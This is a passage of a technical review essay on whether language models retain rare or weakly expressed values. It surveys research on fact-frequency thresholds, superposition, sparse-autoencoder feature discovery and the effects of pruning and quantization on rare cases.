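Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, all chosen at random. Gu and colleagues turned these into sentences using several templates and mixed them with web text. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test each model, they gave it the start of a sentence about someone and checked whether it completed the fact exactly. The table shows the average accuracy of a 70-million-parameter model over three runs, with 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens (word fragments) of training.

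| Biographies' share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4 per cent, so the model had learned nothing measurable at a 20 per cent share and next to nothing at 25. Above that, accuracy rises steeply, though not quite in the sudden jump that the theory predicts. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies came closer to a jump. Its accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30 per cent share and reached 80 per cent at a 40 per cent share.

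The small model probably had room for the biographies. Each person's five facts take about 46 bits, so all 320,000 people take about 15 million. Earlier experiments cited by Gu and colleagues put a model's capacity at about 2 bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for this one. The biographies also appeared often enough. When they made up 20 per cent of the training data, the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens, and accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. They also trained the model at shares of 20, 40 and 80 per cent, adjusting the length of training so that each biography appeared equally often. Accuracy rose from 0.5 per cent at the lowest share to 40 per cent at the middle one and 87 per cent at the highest.

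To measure how the threshold depends on model size, they made some biographies much more common than others and looked for the first group on which a model's accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The frequency of that group was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how quickly the loss on web text improved with size. By the measured exponent, a model a tenth of the size needs facts to be about 14 times as common to learn them ($10^{1.152} \approx 14.2$).

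It is hard to count how often a fact appears in the training data of existing models, so Gu and colleagues tested them with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from the Wikidata database. Each question comes with the monthly page views of a related Wikipedia article, which roughly indicate how often the fact appears online. For each model, they looked for the popularity above which it answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, more steeply in some families than others.

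This procedure would find a threshold even if accuracy fell smoothly as facts became less popular. It supports the claim that larger models learn rarer facts, but it can't show that a model knows nothing below the threshold. Real text also mixes facts of very different difficulty, and Gu and colleagues expect that to smooth out any jump in the average.

### Fewer facts or shorter ones

If the biographies' share of the data can't grow, the theory suggests making each fact more common within that share, for example by discarding some of the biographies. A 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million biographies, at a 20 per cent share, reached 0.4 per cent accuracy. When Gu and colleagues kept only half, accuracy rose to 37 per cent, averaged over everyone, including those whose biographies they had discarded. Keeping 56 per cent gave 40 per cent accuracy, but keeping 62.5 per cent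 gave only 1.2 per cent, because each biography was again too rare.

The other remedy is to add short restatements of the facts. For real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers wrote lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. Adding enough of these to equal 10 per cent of the original text quadrupled the number of birth dates learned, and adding 30 per cent multiplied it by twenty. The total share of biographical text stayed the same. Neither remedy lowered scores on tests of general ability by more than two points.

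For rarely stated norms, the first remedy involves a troubling trade-off. A developer with a little writing from each of a thousand small communities could teach a model the customs of some by discarding the writing of the others, whose customs would be left out. Restatement looks better, because a sentence saying that relatives avoid a dead person's name for a year is much shorter than a memoir from which a reader might work it out. But someone has to know the norm to write it down, and a one-line version leaves out the exceptions. Applying a custom in a letter when the request doesn't mention it is also harder than reciting a birth date.

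### Short of time or short of room?

A weak signal may be missing only because training stopped too soon. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the learning process exactly for deep linear networks, which do nothing but multiply their input by one matrix of weights after another. The relation between inputs and outputs splits into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, a strong pattern separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. The network's grasp of a pattern at time $t$ is

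$$a(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is its small starting value and $\tau$ sets the pace of training. This is an S-shaped curve that ends at $s$, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.01, then at $t = \tau$ the network has learned 88 per cent of the strong one and 7 per cent of the weak one. At $t = 5\tau$, it has learned more than 99 per cent of each. A test at only the earlier time would produce something very like the conjectured retention curve, even though the network was still learning the weak pattern. The network learns the strong pattern first because it has more than one layer. A network with a single matrix learns every pattern at the same relative rate, so at $t = \tau$ it has learned about 63 per cent of each, which is the flat line of uniform degradation.

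Training for longer helps tell the two shortages apart. If time is the problem, a signal that is half as common should take about twice as many steps to learn. Gu and colleagues found this relation for biographies at shares above 40 per cent, but at lower shares the number of steps rose much faster. At a 25 per cent share, reaching 40 per cent accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the larger shares.

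*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) describes a case that looks more like a shortage of training time. It compares models trained in 4-bit arithmetic with models trained at higher precision. On synthetic data, the 4-bit model first fell behind on facts that appeared 256 times, then caught up on those and fell behind on rarer ones. By the end, it had almost no deficit on facts that appeared 32 times or more, and its largest deficit was on facts that appeared two to four times.

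Longer training can also destroy what a model has learned. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the same documents for 100 passes. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its loss on the text never went back up. Anyone using extra training as a test would therefore have to measure recall during training, not just at the end.

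Forgetting could also explain part of the equal-exposure result. For each word of biography, a model trained at a 20 per cent share reads 16 times as much web text as one trained at 80 per cent, so the web text has more chance to overwrite what it learned. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this in small networks trained on 32 tasks at once. They prove that the best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the largest product

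$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of its $j$-th feature. This is the weighted variance of the compression problem under another name. A small network can start to learn a feature that falls below the cut, but updates from the common tasks wipe it out before the next example arrives.

To isolate the effect of forgetting, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for part of training and then supplied all the missed examples at once, keeping the total the same. Longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones. The narrow networks could have learned any of the tasks individually, but training for up to ten times as long didn't improve their results on the mixture. In this setting, limited capacity seems to hurt learning by making networks forget rare tasks. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they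 added rare examples of invented tasks to the ordinary text used to train language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned those tasks.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) instead explains thresholds by competing rates. Some skills need several parts of a network to line up at once, and a partial arrangement has no benefit, so ordinary training tends to undo it. Such a skill forms only if the relevant data arrive often enough to build the arrangement faster than ordinary training undoes it. In Dong's experiments on Pythia models, one such skill appeared in all ten runs above a certain concentration of relevant text and in none of the twelve below it.

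If the models first trained on plain text for too long, they could no longer acquire the skill. Resetting part of their attention weights restored their ability to learn it. The models' size never changed, so it can't explain the failure. This result suggests that text about a custom could come too late in training to have any effect, even if there is enough of it. However, the experiments cover a narrow class of skills in models of modest size.

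### Skills in order of use

Three years before these studies, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a simple account that covers both kinds of shortage. (The title has nothing to do with storing weights in fewer bits.) They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not, and that it learns them in order of how often they help with a prediction. The $k$-th most used skill helps with frequency

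$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with $N$ parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to $N$. The rarest skill it can hold then has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the same power law that Gu and colleagues derived from the knapsack. If the network has plenty of room but each skill needs a fixed number of examples, the rarest skill learned has a frequency proportional to $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. In the model, the tighter of these two limits determines which skills are missing. With Gu and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$, a network ten times larger would learn skills about 19 times rarer, while ten times as much data would allow it to learn skills ten times rarer.

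*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same model to repeated training text and assumes that only distinct examples count towards learning a skill. Under that assumption, training on one essay about a custom a hundred times would not make up for a lack of other essays about it.

Michaud and colleagues tested their account on 500 versions of a puzzle in which a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd number. Some versions were much more common than others. Networks learned them roughly from most to least common, and each version had an approximate network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. In real language models, however, the loss on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything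 a model learns is discrete.

A much larger test partly supports that assumption. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off again. The same pattern appeared when they compared 60 models of increasing size instead of following one model through training, so models seem to learn some tokens only once they are large enough. But they fitted an S-shaped curve to every token, which makes steps more likely to appear, and learning to predict a token is not the same as learning a skill. All 60 models trained on the same 10 billion tokens, so a small model that missed a token might have learned it with more data.

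According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the account predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the account treats skills as independent, although some build on others. A model might therefore learn a rare custom earlier than its frequency suggests if the custom builds on something the model already knows.

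A model's behaviour before it has learned something also matters. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained 163-million-parameter models to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models picked whichever country the text had mentioned more often. Later, they favoured one position in the question, either the first country or the last. When examples of the task made up 0.01 per cent of the data, the models never stopped doing this. At 0.1 per cent, they learned to compare the countries' areas, though they were still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often. Similarly, a model that has dropped the mourning custom may put the name in every letter because that is the more common practice.

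### From birth dates to customs

All these experiments used facts, puzzles or single tokens. A random birth date is an extreme case because nothing else in the data helps to predict it. Gu and colleagues' theory likewise assumes that the facts are unrelated to one another and that the web text contains no information about them. Values are rarely this isolated. For example, a model that has read about other taboos on speaking of the dead could partly infer the mourning custom from very few direct examples.

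The threshold remains even when a model can generalize. Gu and colleagues also mixed in worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. A typical run covered less than 5 per cent of the possible problems, so a model that did well must have learned the procedure. Accuracy still jumped at a certain model size and at a certain share of the data. The same happened when the task was to find the largest of 30 numbers. Generalization lets a wider range of examples help a model reach the threshold, but the model still needs enough of them.

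Facts and values also differ in how much each stored bit reduces loss. A birth city chosen from 200 takes 7.6 bits to store and reduces loss by 7.6 bits each time it comes up, so its priority for storage depends only on its frequency. A broad value such as honesty can reduce loss by much more relative to its size, because the model stores it once and uses it in a very wide range of conversations. On this reasoning, all but the smallest models should keep broad values, and narrow ones should be at risk. The comparison is rough, because a model must also store how to recognize when a value applies, which could take far more bits than the value itself. Many choices also express a value only faintly, as in the 55-to-45 preference, so storing the value reduces loss very little each time.

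A single custom can contain both kinds of information. A model could pick up a reluctance to name the dead from many cultures' writing about grief, but the rule that the silence lasts a year rather than forty days is as arbitrary as a birth date. A small model might well learn the reluctance without ever learning how long it lasts.

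## Can a network keep weak values by letting them overlap with others?

A network has limited storage, which causes the frequency threshold for biographies, and each of its layers can also pass only a limited number of numbers to the next. This limit is the layer's *width*, and in many language models it is at most a few thousand.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this is a condolence letter" or "the mourning custom applies here". Researchers usually picture each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's numbers. If these directions all had to be at right angles, a layer of 4,000 numbers could represent only 4,000 features and would have to drop the rest. *Superposition* means representing more features than the layer has numbers by letting their directions overlap.

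### Ignored, shared or separate

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of $n$ features through a layer of width $m$ and rebuild the list on the other side. If $x$ is the list and $W$ the matrix of weights, the output is

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, $b$ adds a constant to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The loss multiplies each feature's squared error by that feature's importance.

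With five features and a width of two, the result depended on how often the features were active. When all five were active on every input, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as reverse water-filling would. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network kept the four most important in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU kept only the most important features, however rarely the features were active.

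A feature can therefore be ignored, share its directions with other features, or have a dimension to itself. To find where one outcome changes to another, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were active. The outcome changed abruptly at certain points because each arrangement has its own loss, and the best arrangement switches where two of these losses cross.

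*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another outcome, which Tom McGrath reported in a comment on the original work. If two features are both important and often active, the network may point them in the same direction. It can then detect that something is active but cannot reliably distinguish which feature it is. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on the loss in models of this kind, and the bounds are tight when features are very rarely active.

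### Two features in one dimension

The case is easy to work out by hand if each feature is either on or off. Let the first feature have importance 1 and be on with probability $p_1$, and the second have importance $I$ and be on with probability $p_2$. The layer can pass along only one number.

One solution is for the network to reproduce the first feature and always output the second as off. The network is then wrong whenever the second feature is on, so its average loss is $I p_2$.

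The other solution is to pass on the first feature minus the second. A positive number then represents the first feature, and a negative number represents the second.

| Features that are on | Number passed on | Network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Neither |
| First only | 1 | First |
| Second only | −1 | Second |
| Both | 0 | Neither |

This solution fails only when both are on, and it then misses both, so its average cost is $(1+I)$ times the probability of that happening. If the features occur independently, the probability is $p_1 p_2$, and overlap is cheaper when

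$$(1+I)\,p_1 p_2 < I p_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_1 < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

The second feature's frequency cancels out when we compare the loss from overlap with the loss from ignoring the feature. Suppose a norm about addressing strangers politely applies to one input in 10, the mourning custom applies to one in 100,000, and the two are equally important. Ignoring the custom adds an average loss of 0.00001 per input, while letting it overlap with politeness adds 0.000002, a fifth as much. The ratio would be the same if the custom were a thousand times rarer.

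Rarity alone therefore need not make a network drop a value, but low importance can. If an error on the custom mattered only a twentieth as much as an error on politeness, overlap would be worthwhile only if politeness applied to fewer than about 1 input in 21. If it applied to 1 in 10, dropping the custom would be better. This calculation puts a mild preference at greater risk than a rare but firm rule, whereas in the ranking that Huang and colleagues derived, halving a feature's frequency does as much harm as halving its strength.

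Shi and colleagues work through the example for two equally important and equally frequent features. They point out that a network can do slightly better on a dropped feature by always reporting its average. This multiplies the loss from dropping the custom by $1-p_2$, which makes almost no difference for anything rare.

The assumption of independence matters more. Without it, overlap gives the lower loss when the probability that the first feature is on, *given that the second is on*, is below $I/(1+I)$. The mourning custom would overlap badly with a norm about offering sympathy, which applies to practically every letter in which the custom does. It would overlap well with a norm about splitting restaurant bills, because the two would rarely apply together.

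The calculation compares two finished solutions and doesn't show whether training would find the better one. Overlap lowers the loss by only 0.000008 per input in the example, so training would push only weakly toward it. The toy model also gives every feature its own column of weights without counting those weights against its capacity. Overlap lets a model fit more features into the same width but doesn't reduce the storage they need, so a model short of storage could still drop the custom because it is rare.

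Unfinished training can look like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was zero 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of the features still appeared to share directions. This happened because rare features appeared in few training batches and the researchers had stopped training too early.

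### Weak and strong superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, scaled the toy model to as many as 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of overlap through weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero.

With enough weight decay, superposition was weak. The network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, generally the most frequent ones, and left out the rest. Its error was close to the value predicted by adding up the frequencies of the omitted features. A wider network therefore helped more when more of those features were common.

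When they reversed the setting so that it pushed every direction towards a standard length, superposition was strong and the network represented all the features. Its errors came from *interference*, the false signal that one active feature produces along another's direction. For a wide range of frequency patterns, the error was roughly proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width, so doubling the width roughly halved it. This happens because the average squared overlap between directions can't be much less than $1/m$ when there are many more directions than dimensions. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss.

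In strong superposition, frequent features overlap less than rare ones. Only about $m^2/2$ directions can have overlaps as small as this, and the network uses them for the most frequent features. It packs the other features closer together, and some of their overlaps stayed large as the network grew wider. A rare custom in such a network would be easiest to confuse with other rare customs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that real language models are in the strong regime. They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns a model's final activations into predictions. Every token had a direction of substantial length, although there were far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the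 loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the toy model's result.

This is good evidence about tokens, but tokens are a poor stand-in for values because the matrix has a row for every token by design, while no direction is reserved for a value such as a mourning custom. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the training loss may keep the rows for unimportant tokens from shrinking to zero. A model 1,000 wide has room for about 500,000 directions with small overlaps, which is more than enough for 50,000 tokens but may not be enough for every concept in the training text. The match in the loss is also suggestive, though Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism behind it still unestablished.

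### From partial to full representation

A network can use superposition and still drop features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with about 50 active on a typical input. Narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, but only one group of features had directions of normal length, while the directions of the rest had shrunk almost to nothing. As the researchers increased the width, the first group grew until it included every feature. A width of 350, or 3.5 per cent of the number of features, was enough.

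If $n$ is the number of features and $E$ the average number active at once, the width at which the last feature gets a direction grows as

$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

Each feature is active with probability $p = E/n$. Ignoring it costs an amount proportional to $p$, whatever the width. Representing it costs an amount proportional to

$$p \cdot \frac{E}{m}\,\log\frac{1}{p}$$

because the other active features interfere with it, and interference shrinks as the network gets wider. As in the two-feature case, $p$ cancels when we compare the costs, except inside the logarithm. Suppose there were a hundred times as many features, each a hundred times rarer, so that 50 were still active at once. By this formula, the critical width would not even double.

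When some features were more frequent than others, a narrow network was more likely to give the frequent ones a direction, and representing every feature took a wider network than when all were equally frequent. Above that width, the frequent features still had more room and less interference. This fits the conjecture that weakly expressed values are dropped first in narrow networks, which drop rare features outright, but wide networks keep every feature and represent the rare ones with more noise.

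The clean split depends on how uneven the feature frequencies are. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\epsilon}$, Guo and colleagues found two distinct groups for values of $\epsilon$ up to about 1. At $\epsilon = 2$, the length of a feature's direction declined smoothly from the most common feature to the rarest, with no gap. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1 for tokens, which is at the edge of this range. The exponent for values is unknown, so even a network that behaved exactly like the toy model might not have a sharp threshold for them.

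The theory also assumes that each feature is a single direction and treats interference as Gaussian noise. Guo and colleagues tested it only on the toy model, with fresh data at every step, so their tests don't account for how few examples of a rare custom a learner would have in practice.

### What interference would do to a value

A language model might have a direction for "the mourning custom applies here". A later layer measures how far the activations point that way, and every other active feature adds some noise. If all the features have strength 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about $\sqrt{E/m}$ under the approximation used by Guo and colleagues, where $E$ is the number of other active features and $m$ is the layer's width. In a layer 1,000 wide, 10 other features produce noise of 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 250 others, the noise is 0.5.

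Such a model might respect the custom in a short note about a single death, but it would be less reliable in a letter that also covered an estranged brother, a religious holiday and an unpaid debt. Averages can hide this weakness. Guo and colleagues found that a network had to be wider to represent all its features when the number active varied more from one input to the next, even if the average number active stayed the same.

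Interference can also damage the stronger value. In the two-feature example, the network misses both features when both are on. In another example, from Shi and colleagues, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network recovers any one of them perfectly when the other two are inactive. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and no method of reading the activations can distinguish this case from one in which nothing is active.

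Networks can suppress some of the noise by subtracting a small amount from every reading and treating anything below zero as absent. This also reduces real signals and can erase faint ones. A norm that registers only slightly in a given situation would therefore be more likely to disappear than one that registers strongly, so here too mildness may be a bigger problem than rarity.

A probe could find the custom in such a model even if the model behaved erratically. The probe needs only some trace of the custom in the activations, and its test prompts may be simple ones with little interference. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale that starts with whether any trace of the feature is present. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. To show that the model uses the feature, a researcher would have to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour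 changes as expected. Using a feature can also take more room than storing it. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

A probe can also miss a feature that the model represents. Most probes are linear, meaning they add up the activations with fixed weights. When two equally frequent features share one dimension, as in the table, the best linear probe explains only half the variance in each, no matter how rare they are. A probe with a ReLU explains nearly all of it when the features are rare. So a low score on a linear probe doesn't prove that a model has dropped a value.

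Researchers could help distinguish interference from dropping by varying the number of norms in a prompt. A model that had dropped the custom would fail to apply it however many other norms the prompt involved, whereas interference should increase with the number of norms. The prompts would need to be the same length, since long prompts are harder for other reasons.

### Searching for rare features

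Nobody knows in advance which features a real language model has. Researchers often look for them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of candidate features, using only a few at a time. They then look at which texts activate each candidate.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes applying this approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The largest dictionary had room for 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active. It contained features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

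The researchers then looked for features representing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones mostly didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of active features in the dictionary. By that rule, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active features.

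This closely resembles the conjectured retention curve, but it describes the autoencoder, not Claude. The autoencoder is itself a learner with limited capacity, trained mainly to reduce squared error, and it keeps common concepts while missing rare ones, so in that respect it supports the conjecture. It doesn't show that Claude had dropped anything, and the boroughs suggest that Claude hadn't. The autoencoder's training text closely resembled Claude's, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the autoencoder's exposure to a concept mattered or Claude's did. A concept without its own feature may also be present as a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

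Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, recovered more of the rare concepts without changing the model. They further trained an autoencoder for Gemma-2b on physics passages selected from general web text. Its features then covered a much larger share of rare physics terms than those of an autoencoder trained further on the unselected text. They also tried a loss that gives extra weight to the worst errors, which helped the autoencoder learn common and rare concepts more evenly but reduced precision somewhat. Someone looking for a mourning custom would do better with an autoencoder trained on writing about grief than with a general one.

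Even a well-chosen dictionary can mislead. In a set of bird photographs, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no proper match for birds with purple underparts, and attributes this to the small number of examples. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an autoencoder restricted to too few features at a time will blend features that tend to occur together, even when their true directions don't overlap. It might merge the mourning custom with grief in general, so that a model that distinguishes the two would appear to have lost the custom. The opposite error is also possible, since larger dictionaries in the bird study matched more concepts even when the autoencoder was untrained.

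*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how strongly concepts appear in natural images and in the output of four image generators. The mismatch tended to be larger for rare concepts, especially those the generators produced too little of. This is evidence that generators reproduce rare concepts less accurately, though it concerns images rather than values. The study also took its list of concepts from an autoencoder, so it may have missed the rarest ones.

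## What do pruning and quantization remove?

A network can also lose capacity after training, when a developer prunes or quantizes it. Researchers can then test the original and the compressed copy on the same inputs and record which outputs changed. The idea that compression harms rare cases most comes largely from such experiments on image classifiers.

### The images that pruned networks get wrong

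In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on three image datasets, 30 times for each setting. During training, they gradually removed the weights with the smallest absolute values. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, average accuracy barely fell until most of the weights were gone. For each class, the researchers tested whether its accuracy had changed more or less than overall accuracy.

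| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.5% | 119 |

The study used a 5 per cent significance level, at which about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear significant by chance. The result for 30 per cent pruning is close to that number, but the results for heavier pruning are far above it. Some classes did better than average after pruning, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

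Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images on which the most common answer of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, the most common answers differed on about a tenth of ImageNet's test images. These images were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified about 40 per cent of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test images.

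The researchers concluded that compression reduces accuracy on less frequent instances, but their own survey suggests that rarity only partly explains the loss. They asked 85 people, who did not know which images pruning had affected, to describe 1,230 images. Several objects could each have supplied the label in 59 per cent of the affected images, against 40 per cent of the others. Labelling required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, for 44 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others.

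Many of these pictures are ambiguous rather than rare. The selection method also favours ambiguous pictures, because when the unpruned networks are split between two labels, a few changed votes can change the most common label.

### Slope and curvature

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical reason why small groups might suffer more. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights and $\bar\theta$ the weights after pruning, with zeros where pruning removed something. For a group $a$, the increase in loss satisfies

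$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\| + \tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\|^2 + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient, or slope, of the group's loss at the trained weights, and $H_a$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of $H_a$, written $\lambda(H_a)$, measures how sharply the loss curves. The distance between the two sets of weights is the same for every group, so differences in the bound between groups come from slope and curvature.

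Group size enters through the slope. Training stops changing the weights when the slope of the *total* loss is zero, but the slopes for separate groups can still pull in opposite directions. With two groups that have shares $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ of the data,

$$\pi_a g_a + \pi_b g_b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|g_b\| = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}\,\|g_a\|$$

If group $a$ supplies 90 per cent of the data, the slope of the loss for group $b$ is nine times as steep as for group $a$. A small change to the weights can therefore raise the smaller group's loss much faster. With more than two groups this relation may not hold exactly, though Tran and colleagues observed the same trend across five ethnic groups in UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs.

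Curvature depends partly on how uncertain the model is. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives probability $f$ to one answer, the bound on curvature contains the factor $f(1-f)$. This factor is 0.2475 for a prediction of 55 per cent and 0.0475 for one of 95 per cent. Examples close to the boundary between two answers are therefore more vulnerable to compression, even if they belong to a large group.

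The UTKFace experiments, in which a network classified people's ethnicity, showed the pattern the conjecture predicts. As pruning increased, accuracy held steady or rose for White people, who made up 42 per cent of the data. Accuracy for the group labelled "Others", 7 per cent of the data, started lower and dropped sharply.

The bound limits how much a group's loss can rise, but a group with a higher limit doesn't necessarily lose more. In another experiment, the team compared a small network's accuracy at predicting ethnicity across age groups. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.9 points at 30 per cent pruning to 13.4 points at 90 per cent. When they retrained the pruned network with a penalty for unequal losses between groups, the gap at 90 per cent pruning fell to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 56 to 47 per cent.

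The argument about slopes also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers often stop training large language models while the loss is still falling, so the argument applies less directly to these models.

### Popular facts lose a larger share

The strongest evidence against the conjecture comes from language models. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* tested 11 compression methods at various strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It divided PopQA's questions into equal head, middle and tail groups by the page views of their subjects, then compared retention across the groups.

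Compressed models usually still answered head questions best, but they lost a larger fraction of their original accuracy on head questions than on tail questions. Under three common forms of 4-bit quantization, every group's retention, the share of original accuracy it kept, stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the overall figure. The differences were much larger under N:M pruning, which keeps a fixed number of weights in each small block, such as two of every four. Tail retention was 22.7 to 39.5 points above the overall figure, and head retention was 3.6 to 14.4 points below it.

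The researchers repeated the test on Head-to-Tail, a set of about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general topics. They tested 105 combinations of model and compression setting on each set of questions.

| Result, out of 105 combinations | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tail kept a larger fraction than head | 104 | 82 |
| Tail kept a larger fraction than average | 104 | 93 |
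| Head kept a smaller fraction than average | 92 | 49 |
| Head lost more of its correct answers than tail | 93 | 48 |

The bottom row counts only questions the original model answered correctly. By that measure, rare facts keep their advantage on PopQA but lose it on Head-to-Tail.

Heavier compression did not always widen the gap between tail and head. On PopQA, ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, produced its largest gap when it removed 10 to 15 per cent of them: 42 to 53 points, depending on the model. At 25 per cent the gap narrowed, because the models were losing most of their knowledge, head and tail alike. Someone who tested only very light or very heavy compression could easily miss the pattern.

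### Why might rare facts hold up better?

Low starting accuracy could create part of the effect. Retention counts every correct answer after compression, including chance successes on questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 100 of 1,000 tail questions and 400 of 1,000 head questions. Compression makes it lose 40 per cent of its correct answers in each group, but by chance it correctly answers 3 per cent of the questions it used to miss. That leaves 60 + 27 = 87 correct answers in the tail and 240 + 18 = 258 in the head. Retention is 87 per cent for the tail and 64.5 per cent for the head, although the model lost the same proportion of its original correct answers in each group.

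This can't explain most of the PopQA result, since newly correct answers don't affect the bottom row of the table. It probably explains much of the Head-to-Tail result. On Head-to-Tail, the tail had higher retention in 82 combinations, but the head lost more of its correct answers in only 48. So in at least 34 combinations, the tail seems to have had higher retention only because of newly correct answers.

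Many correct answers in the tail may also have been guesses. PopQA includes questions about what sport someone plays or what genre a work belongs to, and a model can sometimes get these right without having heard of the person or the work. The scoring is also lenient, because a response counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere. If the original model knew few tail facts and guessed well, a compressed copy could keep its score by making the same guesses. The paper doesn't test this, but a researcher could by comparing questions that have only a few plausible answers, such as what sport someone plays, with questions that have thousands, such as who someone's parents are.

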